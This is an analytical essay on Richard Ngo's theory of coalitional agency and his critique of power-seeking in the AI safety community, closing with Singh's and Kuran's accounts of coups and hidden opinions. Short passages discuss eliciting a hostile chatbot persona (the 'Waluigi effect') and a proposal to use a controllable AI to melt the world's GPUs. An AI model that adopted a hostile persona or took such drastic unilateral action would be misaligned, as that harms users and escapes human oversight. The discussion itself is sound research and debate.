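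*On The Independence Axiom* traces the best version of this argument to a 1988 result by Peter Hammond. He showed that independence follows if an agent always carries out its plans and, at each step, considers only what can still happen. The essay points out that an agent can give up the second condition and keep the first. It makes the best overall plan at the start and then follows it, even when a later step looks bad on its own. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. Garrabrant's couple do this when they turn down the offer of Boston, so nobody can pump them for money.

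So an agent can drop independence without being exploitable, but only if it can bind its future self. The same holds for the coin toss. Once Alice wins, Bob would like to toss again, and a product rule applied afresh at that point would also favour another toss. The coalition therefore depends on the promise-keeping that Ngo couldn't guarantee in 2024.

### First route: maximisers that bargain over procedures

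In his 2025 essay, Ngo approaches coalitional agency from two directions. He first considers several expected utility maximisers that form a group, and asks how the group should make decisions.

They can't see each other's utilities, so they have to ask, and anyone can lie. Replacing the sum with a product doesn't solve this. Suppose Alice's utility is her share of a cake, x, and Bob's is the square root of his share. The product x√(1 − x) is highest when Alice gets two thirds. If Bob pretends that his utility is also just his share, he gets half instead of a third.

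Ngo therefore looks for incentive-compatible procedures, in which each agent does best by following the rules honestly. His main example is dividing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. But this isn't fully incentive-compatible if the cutter knows the chooser's tastes. For example, Alice might be cutting a cake that is half chocolate and half vanilla to share with Bob. She likes both flavors equally, but she knows Bob only wants chocolate. She can put 51% of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece, and Alice gets almost three quarters of the cake by her own valuation. The method still guarantees that a careful cutter gets at least half by her own valuation, whatever the other person does.

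He also lists simpler procedures. Each subagent could control one type of decision, or the group could pick a decision-maker at random, vote between two options, or let one subagent choose another to delegate to. It could also use different methods for different problems. These procedures all give subagents control that carries over to situations nobody thought of during the negotiations, whereas bargaining over outcomes would require the group to decide in advance what to do in every possible situation.

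Ngo suggests that the group could use a standard bargaining solution, such as Nash's, to choose its procedure, though he knew of little work on this. Economists have studied the related problem of what happens when some members can leave together. In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) maximise the product of the members' gains over what each would get alone, and treat the threats of smaller coalitions as limits on the possible deals. In their model, each coalition bargains internally but competes with the others. The model might help to explain which coalitions can survive, but its members bargain over payoffs, while Ngo wants them to bargain over rules.

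Another problem with the first route is that the merged group may not be an agent. A maximiser has beliefs and goals, but a voting rule or a cake-cutting method only turns the members' inputs into a decision. If merging agents doesn't produce an agent, the theory isn't scale-free.

### Second route: active inference with internal markets

Ngo's second route starts from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent's goals are a kind of prediction. It builds on predictive coding, which models the brain as a stack of layers. Each layer predicts the activity of the one below, and the lower layer sends back the errors in those predictions. When a prediction conflicts with an observation, the agent can revise the prediction or act to make it true. A goal is a belief so rigid that acting to make it true is easier than giving it up. For example, if you very strongly predict that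 your arm will be raised, your motor neurons raise it.

An active inference agent can represent its goals as a probability distribution P over outcomes. If you define the utility of an outcome o as log P(o), then, setting aside the value of gathering information, the agent maximises expected utility. Ngo likes this because it unifies beliefs and goals, but he thinks active inference lacks a good account of conflict between goals inside one agent. The usual method averages the parts' predictions and gives more weight to the more confident ones, so a part can gain influence by exaggerating its confidence.

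He proposes three replacements.

Subagents trade contracts in a prediction market, and the prices serve as the whole agent's beliefs. Each contract pays out if a particular event happens. If a contract that pays 1 when it rains costs 0.60, a subagent that thinks the chance of rain is 70% can buy one and expect to gain 0.10. Subagents that predict well get richer and have more influence over future prices, and they can specialise in the topics they know best. Garrabrant and others had already used traders like these in a mathematical model of how to reason about uncertain logical claims.

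**Auctions for actions.** A subagent can profit from predicting one small part of a plan, but carrying out the plan requires control over many parts at once. Ngo therefore suggests that subagents bid for the right to act. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so no subagent gains by lying about what its plan is worth to it. Suppose three subagents have plans worth 7, 5 and 3 to them. If they all bid honestly, the first wins, pays 5 and gains 2. It would gain the same amount by bidding 6, and would lose the auction by bidding 4. The second could win by bidding 8, but it would pay 7 for a plan worth 5.

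In the slightly different model Ngo points to, which Abram Demski and others developed, subagents bid for control and then receive the reward their plan earns. Ngo notes that a rational subagent will never bid more than it expects to earn. But if winners pay their own bids, they have a reason to bid less than that, so the first subagent would try to offer only slightly more than 5. The second-price rule fixes this in a single auction, but bidders can still collude. If the second subagent agreed to stay out, the price would fall from 5 to 3.

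Markets work for predictions because people can eventually settle the bets by checking what happened. They can't settle disagreements about what matters that way, so Ngo turns to voting. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out an ideal voting system. If at least three outcomes can win and voters can rank them in any order, the only non-random system in which nobody ever gains by misreporting their ranking is a dictatorship, where one voter always gets their favourite.

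Ngo suggests random ballot voting, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed for a "moral parliament" of ethical views. The system draws one vote at random and picks that voter's favourite. Voters can safely name their real favourite, because a vote only counts when it is drawn, and then it decides the outcome. But honest voting can leave everyone worse off than a compromise would. Suppose two subagents have equal votes, and each one's favourite is worth 10 to itself and 0 to the other, while a compromise is worth 8 to both. Honest voting gives each an expected value of 5, but if they agree to vote for the compromise, each gets 8.

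Ngo welcomes deals like this because pairs of subagents could merge their votes, then pairs of pairs, building up a hierarchy of coalitions. He also admits that bargaining makes the system vulnerable to threats, since subagents have a reason to start with extreme positions to extract concessions. I think this is a serious problem for his plan, because random ballots encourage subagents to vote honestly but only produce good compromises if subagents negotiate, which undermines that honesty.

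The coalitional agency hypothesis is that Ngo's two routes lead to the same kind of agent. If maximisers bargained ideally over how to make decisions, they would often converge on something like this mixture of markets, auctions and votes. The market prices would then be the coalition's beliefs and the results of its votes would be its goals, so it would count as an agent again. His best support is Andrew Critch's work on agents that form a joint policy. In Critch's model, the agents bet their influence on disagreements about the future, much like traders in a prediction market, so those with better predictions end up with more power. The support for auctions and voting is weaker, and Ngo described the whole proposal as "vague and tentative".

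### Kulveit's hierarchical agency

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, has been looking for a similar theory. *Hierarchical Agency* (Kulveit, 2024) describes what he is looking for through a lightly edited conversation with Claude. He is interested in cases where it helps to treat both a whole and its parts as agents, such as a corporation and its departments. A random crowd usually doesn't qualify, because you can predict its behavior well enough without attributing goals to it.

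Kulveit wants a formalism that treats the whole and its parts as the same type of mathematical object, gives that object something like goals or beliefs, and is rich enough to describe real conflicts between levels. One of his examples is agents that vote and produce a contract. This fails his first requirement because a contract isn't an agent, and Ngo's first route has the same problem. Like Ngo, Kulveit is drawn to active inference because it expresses everything as roughly one type of thing, beliefs.

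Kulveit and Ngo differ mostly in emphasis. Kulveit focuses more on how a whole treats its parts. He wants to be able to say that a company has gained agency at its employees' expense, or that a person is being kind to their own conflicting desires. Ngo focuses on what keeps the parts honest. He also prefers the name "coalitional" to "hierarchical", because a theory with three layers doing three different jobs would be hierarchical but not scale-free, while coalitions usually divide into smaller coalitions.

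A reviewer of Kulveit's post suggested a toy test in which a group has collective intent, and so counts as one agent, if its joint decision is the unique best choice for some set of beliefs and some utility function. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. If both toss coins, each might have a good individual reason, but no single expected utility maximiser in charge of both could find the double toss strictly better than every fixed pair of choices. So the pair doesn't count as an agent. By this test, Alice and Bob also stop being one agent when they toss for the cake, which is when Ngo and Garrabrant think they are acting well together. The debate therefore depends heavily on the definition of an agent.

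### Objections to the theory

A critic who had heard Ngo speak at a conference on agent foundations argued that coalitions are unstable. Subagents might choose a leader at random and let it rule, he said, which would turn the coalition back into an ordinary maximiser. He compared a well-optimised agent to a Portuguese man o' war, a sea creature that is a colony of specialised organisms. They work together so closely that you can treat the colony as a single animal and its members as parts.

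Ngo replied that a random leader is a very bad deal compared with the available compromises. He agreed that coalitions can collapse, just as countries can fall into dictatorship, but argued that countries that become dictatorships tend to be overtaken by those that don't. His first point holds when compromise creates value, as in the voting example, where a random leader gives each subagent an expected 5 instead of 8. But with the indivisible cake, a random leader is as good as any other option. His second point is a historical claim that needs much more evidence, and another commenter thought AI could reverse the trend by making dictatorships less dependent on their workers.

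Even without a dictator, a coalition might work badly. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo mentioned the economist Robin Hanson's idea of organisational rot, in which an organisation becomes dysfunctional as the divisions between its parts break down. Letting every subagent weigh in on every decision seems likely to cause this. Ngo suggested giving subagents clear areas of responsibility or occasionally reorganising them, but they would find it hard to trust a reorganisation from the top.

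The same critic defended AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it, but it might still be the standard that good agents approach. The critic noted that simple chess engines separate their beliefs from their goals and have no obvious subagents, and that a rough approximation of AIXI has learned various games from scratch. He thought that if coalitions are useful, it is because they help an agent learn about the world and achieve its goals.

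Ngo agreed that coalitional agents and AIXI converge in the limit of perfect planning. But he thinks even significantly superhuman AIs will be far from this limit, because they will still need to invent new concepts. When one subagent proposes a clever plan, another should be able to object that plans like this usually fail, even if it can't criticise the plan on its own terms. He was also happy to treat very simple subagents as maximisers with narrow goals, like picking up a cup within the next second, so that agents don't have to divide into subagents forever.

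Ngo doesn't reject expected utility outright, which I think makes his position more plausible. It also makes the theory harder to test, because neither side has said exactly how a realistic agent's behaviour should differ from a rough approximation of AIXI. The critic later became less convinced that Bayesian reasoning, on which AIXI relies, is a complete theory of intelligence, but he still wasn't persuaded that coalitions were the right replacement.

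Results in machine learning don't yet settle whether the theory holds. DeepSeek and other developers have built leading language models as mixtures of experts, which send each input to a few specialised parts of a network. The critic thought this design wasn't worth using, and argued that the best systems don't look like coalitions. But these experts are blocks of parameters, and nobody has shown that they have goals or bargain with each other. Ngo, by contrast, thinks many important human subagents are so sophisticated that describing one would also mean describing a whole person. This separates his view from shard theory, a rival account in which human values consist of many fairly simple learned responses to particular situations.

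Someone else asked why agents need to be coalitions, since a single agent could choose to listen to others and act as their coalition would want. Ngo compared this to saying that economists don't need the concept of a company because individuals could make separate contracts. Studying one company policy is often easier than studying every relationship it affects. This is a good argument that describing agents as coalitions is useful, but it doesn't show that every intelligent agent must be one.

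The last doubts are about the theory's aim to be scale-free. One commenter suggested that selection pressure might explain how far ahead an agent plans and how widely it cooperates. Ants in a colony, for example, mostly cooperate because they survive or die together. But selection pressure wouldn't explain how millions of humans can build a country and start a space programme. To explain that, you need to know how creatures at a particular scale generalise their values, and a theory that makes the same claims about every scale could easily miss this.

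Ngo partly concedes this. He told his conference critic that coalitional agency was an interesting philosophical hypothesis but needed "much more mathematical structure and insight" to become a meaningful theory. But in 2026 he wrote that he still believed "the principles of agency are scale-free", and that evidence from economics, sociology and politics could therefore significantly improve technical alignment work. That inference seems too quick to me. Studying politics can give you ideas about minds even if different laws govern the two, but in that case the analogy will sometimes mislead you.

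### What has been proved

Ngo has since helped supply some of the missing mathematics. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025), which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, treats each subagent i as a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes. The subagent's utility for an outcome o is log Pᵢ(o), so it prefers the outcomes it considers likely, as in active inference. Lee, Kondor and Ngo chose this utility because language models learn by maximising the log-probability of their training text.

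They combine the subagents by multiplying their probabilities, with weights βᵢ that add up to 1, and rescaling so that the result P is a probability distribution too:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

Statisticians call this logarithmic pooling. A subagent benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own distribution. The combined agent is the same type of object as its parts, so this model passes Kulveit's first test.

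Lee and colleagues prove that when there are only two outcomes, two subagents with different beliefs can't both benefit from pooling them, because the pooled probability must fall between theirs. If Alice gives "yes" an 80% chance and Bob gives it 60%, an equally weighted pool gives it about 71%. Bob prefers that to his own figure, but Alice doesn't. If one favours "yes" and the other favours "no", both lose.

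With three or more outcomes, everyone can benefit from pooling. In an example with my own numbers, Alice and Bob each give 70% to the same outcome. Alice gives 29.9% to her second choice and 0.1% to Bob's, and Bob does the reverse. Pooling with equal weights gives their shared favourite about 95%, because each nearly vetoes the other's second choice. Each person's expected utility rises from about −0.62 to −0.53.

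Lee and colleagues derive a formula in which a subagent benefits only if the pool is less uncertain than the subagent was alone, and that reduction outweighs the difference between their distributions. So a coalition that benefits all its members must be more decisive than any of them. The formula captures one advantage of agreeing on a compromise but leaves out others, like sharing resources or knowing different things.

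Other results fit well with Ngo's political analogies. For some sets of subagents, no choice of positive weights lets all of them benefit. A subagent can gain from joining a coalition while one of its own parts loses, much as a country might gain from a treaty that hurts one of its regions. If a distribution splits into subagents that all strictly benefit, slightly different distributions can be split this way too, so these coalitions can survive small changes.

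The paper also proves that you can split any distribution in its model into as many different subagents as you like. This makes the theory flexible, but it also means that you can't use the existence of such a split to judge whether a neural network really has subagents. The paper acknowledges that the components need not match any identifiable circuit or persona in a trained model.

The same caution applies to their result on the "Waluigi effect", where training a chatbot to be helpful seems to make it easier to bring out a hostile opposite. They show that strengthening a good persona necessarily strengthens an opposing one if the model's overall behaviour stays nearly the same and no component aligned with the good persona is weakened. They also prove that, to a first approximation, deliberately bringing out the bad persona and then suppressing it reduces bad behaviour more than reinforcing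 the good one alone. The results are mainly theoretical, so experiments are needed to show whether this works on real chatbots.

Two features of the paper are in tension with Ngo's 2025 essay. First, it adds up the subagents' log-utilities with fixed weights, which is Harsanyi's method, although it avoids the all-or-nothing result of the cake example by converting the total into probabilities instead of picking the single best outcome. Second, it proves that linear pooling, a weighted average of the subagents' distributions, can never leave some subagents better off and none worse off. The paper explains that linear pooling is equivalent to picking a subagent at random and letting it decide. Random ballot voting, Ngo's preferred way to combine values, works in much the same way unless the voters bargain first.

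The proofs also leave out bargaining. The subagents in the paper can't lie, make threats, break promises or choose their own procedure, and somebody else sets their weights. Ngo has said that real insight might come from asking which coalitional structure subagents would converge on if they bargained over it, and under what conditions. The theorems establish when a particular kind of merger can benefit every subagent, but Ngo's question is still open.

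## Why does Ngo say the AI safety community seeks power?

Ngo thinks the AI safety community seeks power because most of what it does to prevent a catastrophe also makes it more powerful. He argued this in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), which he posted four months before he left OpenAI. People in the community may have excellent motives, he wrote, but outsiders can't check them, so outsiders resist and will resist harder as AI becomes more important. Much of his later criticism builds on this essay, including his charge that alignment work helped to speed up AI.

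### What counts as seeking power

Ngo calls a group structurally power-seeking if it tends to take actions that significantly increase its power. The definition doesn't depend on motives, so a group can meet it without being selfish or misguided. Ngo accepts that doing the right thing for the right reasons often involves gaining some power.

Ngo gives six examples of the AI safety community seeking power. It tries to raise a lot of money, gain influence in governments and companies, and recruit university and even high school students. It favours people who worry about AI risk when it hands out jobs and grants. It also tries to control which values AIs end up with, and to stop the release of some research and of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

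Nobody can get anything done without some of this. Ngo's claim is that the AI safety community does more of it than most other advocacy groups, for three reasons:

- Its members are unusually consequentialist, meaning that they judge actions by their results. Money and influence help with almost any result, so people who reason this way soon conclude that they should get more of both. People who think more about duty or character often find that conclusion distasteful.
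- They feel a strong sense of urgency and responsibility. Many believe that the rest of the world won't act until it's too late, and that somebody therefore needs a central plan.
- They concentrate on elites who share similar motivations. Ngo puts this down partly to the movement's youth, partly to how abstract the risks are, and partly to the kind of people who started it.

He added a fourth reason, rapid growth, in the comments. The first reason closely resembles the instrumental convergence thesis from his 2022 paper, except that here it applies to the people who worry about AI.

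### Why good motives don't help

Ngo argues, roughly, that people look past stated motives and ask how a policy would change the balance of power because a power-hungry group would give the same reasons as a sincere one. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 30% chance (the number is not Ngo's) that a group lobbying for AI licences mainly wants power. Either kind of group would talk about protecting humanity just as much, so hearing the group's reasons leaves the senator at 30%. Ngo thinks looking past stated motives is a useful habit in a world where arguments are often excuses made up afterwards. It also means that people will sometimes resist good policies.

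Ngo listed several kinds of backlash that had already happened by 2024. Critics had attacked developers for not releasing their models, and billionaires for funding so much of the field. Journalists had written about AI safety as something like a conspiracy. AI ethics researchers had asked whose values the AIs would have. An accelerationist movement, which wants technology to advance as fast as possible, had formed around open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify).

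Ngo thought bad publicity was easy to overrate, and that avoiding it often does more harm than the publicity itself. But damage to a reputation accumulates, and it pushes both sides into an "us versus them" attitude that makes it harder to find out what is true.

In 2024 few people fought for control over AI because few believed it was an important kind of power. Those who already took AGI seriously could invest money, time and contacts early and end up with far more influence later. Safety advocates had already helped to found three leading AGI companies. But Ngo expected that as the stakes rose, people who are extremely good at winning power struggles would join in, making it harder for a movement that depends on winning them to succeed.

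One reader, Will Aldred, suggested that the community could get better at power struggles. He admitted that this was uncooperative but thought it worth pursuing to some degree. But Ngo argued in another exchange that a movement that wants to win has to recruit politically savvy people, who tend to undermine the altruistic, truth-seeking culture it started with.

### Legitimacy and competence

Ngo's first recommendation was to focus more on legitimacy, through work that informs the public or creates mechanisms to keep AGI from concentrating power. A group that followed this advice might publish what it knows about a risk and let elected governments decide how to respond, even if it expected them to pass a weaker law than it wanted. Ngo acknowledged to a critic that prioritizing legitimacy makes it harder to get your own ideas implemented when others disagree.

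His second recommendation was to care more about whether decision-makers are broadly competent and less about whether they already worry about AI. He expected the worry to spread anyway as AI improves. He also expected confusing and stressful situations to become more common, so it would matter more that decision-makers can respond sensibly. If a government is choosing a regulator, for example, the community should put less effort into getting its own person the job.

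Lukas Gloor objected that people who don't take AI risk seriously probably lack some important kind of competence. Ngo agreed, but said that people who do take it seriously typically lack other kinds. Few people have both the habit of thinking first that goes with taking very abstract ideas seriously and the habit of acting first that goes with operating in a fast-moving environment.

Ngo later added a third point, which he thought might be the most important in practice. If you believe it's your job to "ensure" that AI goes well, you'll want to control everyone who might spoil your plan. They will push back, which will worry you more and make you want more control. He suggested aiming instead for contributions that make a good outcome more likely if the wider world cooperates.

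When a commenter asked what this meant for policy, Ngo proposed that people design their proposals to be useless in, say, 20% of the scenarios they worry about, or leave 20% of the work to others, because trying to cover the last 20% provokes disproportionate resistance. By this reasoning, people who mainly fear AGI in the hands of big companies or governments should basically ignore open source. Another commenter pointed out that big companies and open source overlapped, since Meta was the largest supplier of open models at the time.

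Much of this depends on how dangerous AI is. One critic thought that broad competence and broad legitimacy would both fall well short of what humanity needs. He wanted power to go to people with a rare combination of qualities, with limits on how they could use it. Ngo replied that critics like him had overestimated the likelihood of doom, and that people very easily come to believe they need more power. The critic answered that Ngo was also relying on his own estimate of the danger. That seems right, since a plan that leaves a fifth of the work to strangers is reckless unless they have time to correct their mistakes.

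### The view from OpenAI

Ngo's post originally didn't mention where he worked, and several readers objected. One wrote that OpenAI was trying to gain far more power than any group in history, and that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was people trying to stop him and his colleagues from doing that. Another compared him to a tobacco company employee advising anti-smoking campaigners. The advice might be sincere and useful, but OpenAI would probably benefit if the AI safety community had less influence.

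Ngo added a disclaimer and a note in which he called AGI companies strongly power-seeking too. He said he had focused on the AI safety community because everybody already knew this about the companies. He didn't think people should have to disclose that their colleagues influence them, but he accepted that employees may consciously or unconsciously leave out ideas that could get them in trouble.

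This last concession looks more important now, given the fear of OpenAI's executives that Ngo described in 2026. That doesn't show that fear shaped this essay, and the argument should be judged on its merits anyway. But his answer about companies is weak. Even if everybody knows that companies seek power, the companies still get it, and if the AI safety community is one of the few groups holding them back, a more modest community could leave power more concentrated.

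### Does the definition cover too much?

One commenter gave the example of Alice, who goes to a networking event hoping to meet someone who can help her get a job in housing policy. He thought most people would find it ridiculous to call this power-seeking, and that it wouldn't provoke anyone. He suspected Ngo of moving between a bold claim, that gaining any kind of influence triggers resistance, and a modest one he agreed with, that some ways of gaining influence have social drawbacks that people underestimate.

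Ngo replied that one grain of sand isn't a heap but a million grains are. Alice isn't seeking power when she goes to one event, but she is if she pitches herself to every powerful person she can find. He also explicitly rejected the modest claim, since he was talking about gaining power in general. He thought the hope of avoiding resistance by being cleverer was "mostly an illusion". Individuals can often avoid resistance with enough social skill, but movements have a much harder time escaping the tradeoff.

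This settles which claim Ngo is making, but it fits badly with his advice. He described legitimacy and competence as ways to achieve your goals with less power. Yet he ends the essay by looking forward to more people becoming worried enough to "join our coalition", and a coalition gains power as it grows. If such growth provokes less resistance than lobbying or fundraising, then how a movement gains power matters a great deal, which is close to what the commenter said.

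### One community or several?

Other readers denied that there was a single community to criticise. One said the people interested in AI safety were too diverse to criticise as one group, and that Ngo should have blamed the alignment community in the San Francisco Bay Area. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, thought even that was too broad. He put Lightcone and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, in a different camp from Constellation and Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field. He said Open Philanthropy's main donor had ruled out giving Lightcone money.

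Ngo compared this to an Episcopalian telling a Muslim or an atheist that he has no shared power base with the Baptists. Differences that seem huge to members of these groups seem tiny to outsiders. He proposed testing this by looking at how fiercely the factions fight each other and how many policies they share. He thought AI safety groups fought each other much less harshly than they fought accelerationists, and that most of them supported AI legislation and efforts to persuade policymakers of the danger.

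Habryka thought Ngo was underestimating the hostility. He said he had taken steps, within reasonable bounds, to get the effective altruism community to shut down. He also agreed with much of Ngo's argument. He had tried to build neutral institutions because he expected plans of the form "me and my friends get powerful" to use up most of their resources fighting people with similar plans. Ngo was happy to call Lightcone one of the least power-seeking organisations in the movement.

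A long side argument concerned MIRI, whose members had discussed using a controllable AI to stop anyone from building a more dangerous one. Their usual example was melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI models. Some readers called this a plan to take over the world, and Habryka said that MIRI had wanted to draw up a plan for someone else to carry out. Ngo thought they were all missing his point, which was that outsiders can't verify that anyone will use so much power only in the "right way", so they will defend themselves in either case.

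Ngo's analogy works well for predicting reactions, because the people reacting are outsiders who don't study the factions. It is less helpful as a basis for advice, because Lightcone can behave modestly and still suffer from a backlash against groups it opposes.

### Compared with which movements?

Ngo gave no figures for his claim that the AI safety community seeks power more than most advocacy groups do, and one commenter thought it was based on "vibes". The commenter pointed out that environmentalists had spent over $30 million on lobbying in 2023, had political parties in 90 countries, and were in government in five of them. He put spending on AI safety lobbying at around $2 million, citing an article in Politico. Environmentalists also have elite clubs and urgent deadlines, such as the claimed point of no return in 2030.

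Ngo answered that he had written "most" groups and that demanding certainty was unfair. Because movements differ in too many ways to compare easily, he had pointed to traits that set AI safety apart. But those traits are only reasons to expect more power-seeking. The lobbying totals don't refute him, since environmentalism is much older and larger, but nobody in the debate offered a comparison that adjusted for size, so his ranking remains a guess. His warning about backlash could hold even if the ranking is wrong, because outsiders only have to notice that a group is gaining power.

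Another commenter argued that environmentalists were bound to meet resistance because they wanted polluters to pay for their pollution. This explanation of the environmental case would be more awkward for Ngo. It implies that opponents react to how much a movement would cost them, and that they would fight a weak movement harder than a powerful one if the weak one's demands were more expensive.

### Did the backlash come?

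In the comments, Ngo claimed that attacks on open source had helped turn accelerationism from a collection of anonymous Twitter accounts into an organised political force, and forecast that this might well lead to a Trump White House strongly opposed to AI regulation. He had seen flags on which accelerationists dared opponents to "come and take" their GPUs, and had met several principled libertarians who moved towards accelerationism because of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. When a commenter asked for more evidence, he said he couldn't think of any he could easily show, and that he was relying on impressions from knowing people in both camps. Trump did win, and his administration's AI czar, David Sacks, became a fierce critic of AI safety groups. But as the commenter had argued, people who want the fastest possible progress would presumably have opposed regulation anyway.

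The biggest test since then began in August 2025 with the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC. Super PACs can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. According to Piper's *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (2026), the group's funders were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* (2026) reported that its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had pushed through the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) also gives the bill as the reason for the attack. Bores's campaign, quoted in the appeal *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, said the group had pledged $10 million to defeat him and that its founders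 wanted to "make an example" of him.

Ngo was right that far more powerful players would enter the fight. But we don't need a theory of defence mechanisms to explain why an AI executive and an investor in AI companies would oppose a politician who wants to regulate AI. Piper calls their approach the "crypto playbook", and cryptocurrency firms spent heavily on elections without any alignment community to provoke them. It's also hard to see how Bores could have looked more legitimate, since he was an elected politician who got a bill through a legislature.

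Leading the Future's messages fit the simpler explanation too. According to Bores's supporters, its attack ads didn't mention AI safety because its own position was so unpopular. They said another PAC, backed by Palantir, attacked him for having worked at Palantir. Leading the Future's sister organisation, Build American AI, tried to make people worry about China. The AI newsletter Obsolete quotes journalist Taylor Lorenz's report that marketing agencies had offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread that message. If voters resented the AI safety community's power, these groups would have had good reason to use that resentment.

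Bores gained support after the attacks. The ads may have been bad, or the publicity may have helped him. Voters may also have disliked seeing AI investors try to buy an election, which would be a good example of the defence mechanism Ngo described, working against the industry. One defender of the AI safety community argued that commercial interests had already created the opposition, and that the community's pursuit of influence had at most activated and organised it. Ngo could accept most of that, since he too was talking about what turned scattered opponents into a movement. They would still disagree about whether restraint could have prevented the movement from forming.

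Better evidence for Ngo's view comes from the attack on Humans First, an advocacy group that calls itself a nonpartisan movement for putting AI's future "in the hands of everyday people". The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called it a fake grassroots campaign that effective altruists had built to infiltrate the American right, and described their policy agenda as "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language". According to a member of Humans First, Sacks made the same charge on X. As Ngo predicted, the critics ignored the group's stated purpose and reasoned from its funding and connections. But they also opposed AI regulation itself, which gave them another reason to accuse its supporters of seeking power.

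The same episode counts against his advice. Humans First held town halls and spoke to the general public, the kind of work Ngo expected people to trust more. If critics trace the money to the same donors, public outreach can look like another way to gain power.

Later readers drew opposite lessons about outreach. One argued in a LessWrong review of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* that Ngo had badly underestimated how hard it is to keep any prominent issue from becoming partisan in America. The reviewer argued that voters have sorted socially into two camps, and that without electoral reform AI safety will polarise as it gets more attention, however cooperative its advocates are. If so, informing the public has a downside that Ngo left out. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement should build a broad coalition out of people's anxiety and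 anger about AI. It says ordinary people's frustration with billionaire AI executives is more widespread than the AI safety community seems to realise. That supports Ngo's complaint about the focus on elites, though most of the anger it describes is at the companies.

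## How do groups win and lose power, and why does Ngo want AI safety to study it?

Ngo thinks groups win power largely by making people expect them to win, and lose it when those expectations change. He set this out in *Power Lies Trembling* (2025), a review of three books. He gave a talk, *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, to effective altruists in Boston before the 2024 US election, and posted the transcript in March 2025. In it he argued that AI safety now affects whole governments and industries, so people who work on it without understanding politics may do great harm with good intentions. His account of how power shifts is fairly convincing, but his account of current politics relies partly on graphs that readers strongly criticized.

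### Joining the side that will win

*Power Lies Trembling* discusses Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups; Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), about people who hide their opinions; and Søren Kierkegaard's *Fear and Trembling* (1843), about Abraham's willingness to sacrifice his son at God's command. Ngo uses Singh and Kuran to explain how power shifts. He turns to Kierkegaard for the more personal problem of how to act when you are part of what you're trying to predict.

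Singh spent a year in Ghana, which had ten coup attempts between 1966 and 1983, and interviewed people on both sides. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, he examined seven of Ghana's coup attempts closely and analysed coups worldwide from 1950 to 2000. His dataset covers 471 attempts, about half of which failed.

Singh thinks a coup is a coordination game. Officers mostly want to be on the winning side, to protect themselves and their troops and to avoid needless bloodshed, so they care less about which side they like than about which side the other officers will choose. People usually think of a coup as more like an election or a battle. In the first view, a coup succeeds if enough people are unhappy with the government. In the second, the plotters win by striking in secret and seizing the places from which the government runs the country.

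An officer's own opinion might matter little in deciding whether he joins a coup. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that he loses 10 points if he ends up on the losing side and gains 1 if he backs the side he prefers and it wins. An officer who hates the government should join the coup if he thinks its chance of success is above about 48%. One who supports the government should join if he thinks it is above about 52%. If a rumour convinces both of them that the chance is 60%, they both join.

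Orbach (2017), in a review of Singh's book, compares this to Northcote Parkinson's satirical advice to win votes in parliament by surrounding a wavering politician with your supporters and convincing him that everyone is about to vote your way.

This would explain why plotters seize radio stations, and also palaces and parliaments, which have little military value. They use the radio to announce that they have already won, and rarely to argue that the government is bad. A soldier who doesn't believe the announcement may still go along with the coup because he thinks other soldiers will believe it. Singh calls this "making a fact".

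A few generals can also use a meeting to make it look as if everyone supports a coup, even if almost everyone in the room is against it. They open by supporting the coup and then ask whether anyone objects, and the others' silence looks like agreement. In 1978, nearly all of Ghana's senior officers wanted to remove President Acheampong, but they couldn't all meet without him. When he sent a general a letter criticising the command structure, the general used it as an excuse to call a series of meetings, which ended in a bloodless coup in the president's office.

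Rank and weapons matter less than you might expect. Jerry Rawlings, a low-ranking Ghanaian soldier, carried out a successful coup with fewer than a dozen armed troops. The government had broadcast warnings about him and begged people not to cooperate, which made it look weak. The 1991 Soviet coup plotters included most of the government's senior members, but they let Boris Yeltsin escape to the Russian parliament. They surrounded him with overwhelming force, then bickered and eventually lost heart while he made speeches and his allies spread rumours that the coup was failing.

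*Power Lies Trembling* leaves room for the other two models alongside Singh's. If the Soviet plotters had captured Yeltsin at the start, as the battle model recommends, he couldn't have rallied anyone. Ngo also thinks Singh makes few predictions in advance, so he offers his own: radio will stay important for coups in developing countries, even though most people there now get their news elsewhere. He expects this because radio listeners know that everyone else is listening to the same few stations, while the internet has too many channels for people to know that.

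### Opinions that people keep to themselves

Kuran thinks similar forces shape what people say about almost every political topic. Preference falsification is his term for stating in public a preference that you don't hold in private. If dissent is risky and each person thinks they are nearly alone, an unpopular policy can survive for decades. Once a few people speak up, others learn that they aren't alone, and public opinion can change very quickly, which is called a preference cascade.

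Kuran's main American example is race. He argues that slavery and segregation both lasted well after white opinion had turned against them, because people didn't know that others had changed their minds too. He cites a survey from the 1970s in which 18% of white Americans favoured segregation but 47% believed that most white Americans did. Because the survey came after the civil rights laws of the 1960s, it shows that people still misjudged each other then, but not that the same mistake had delayed the laws.

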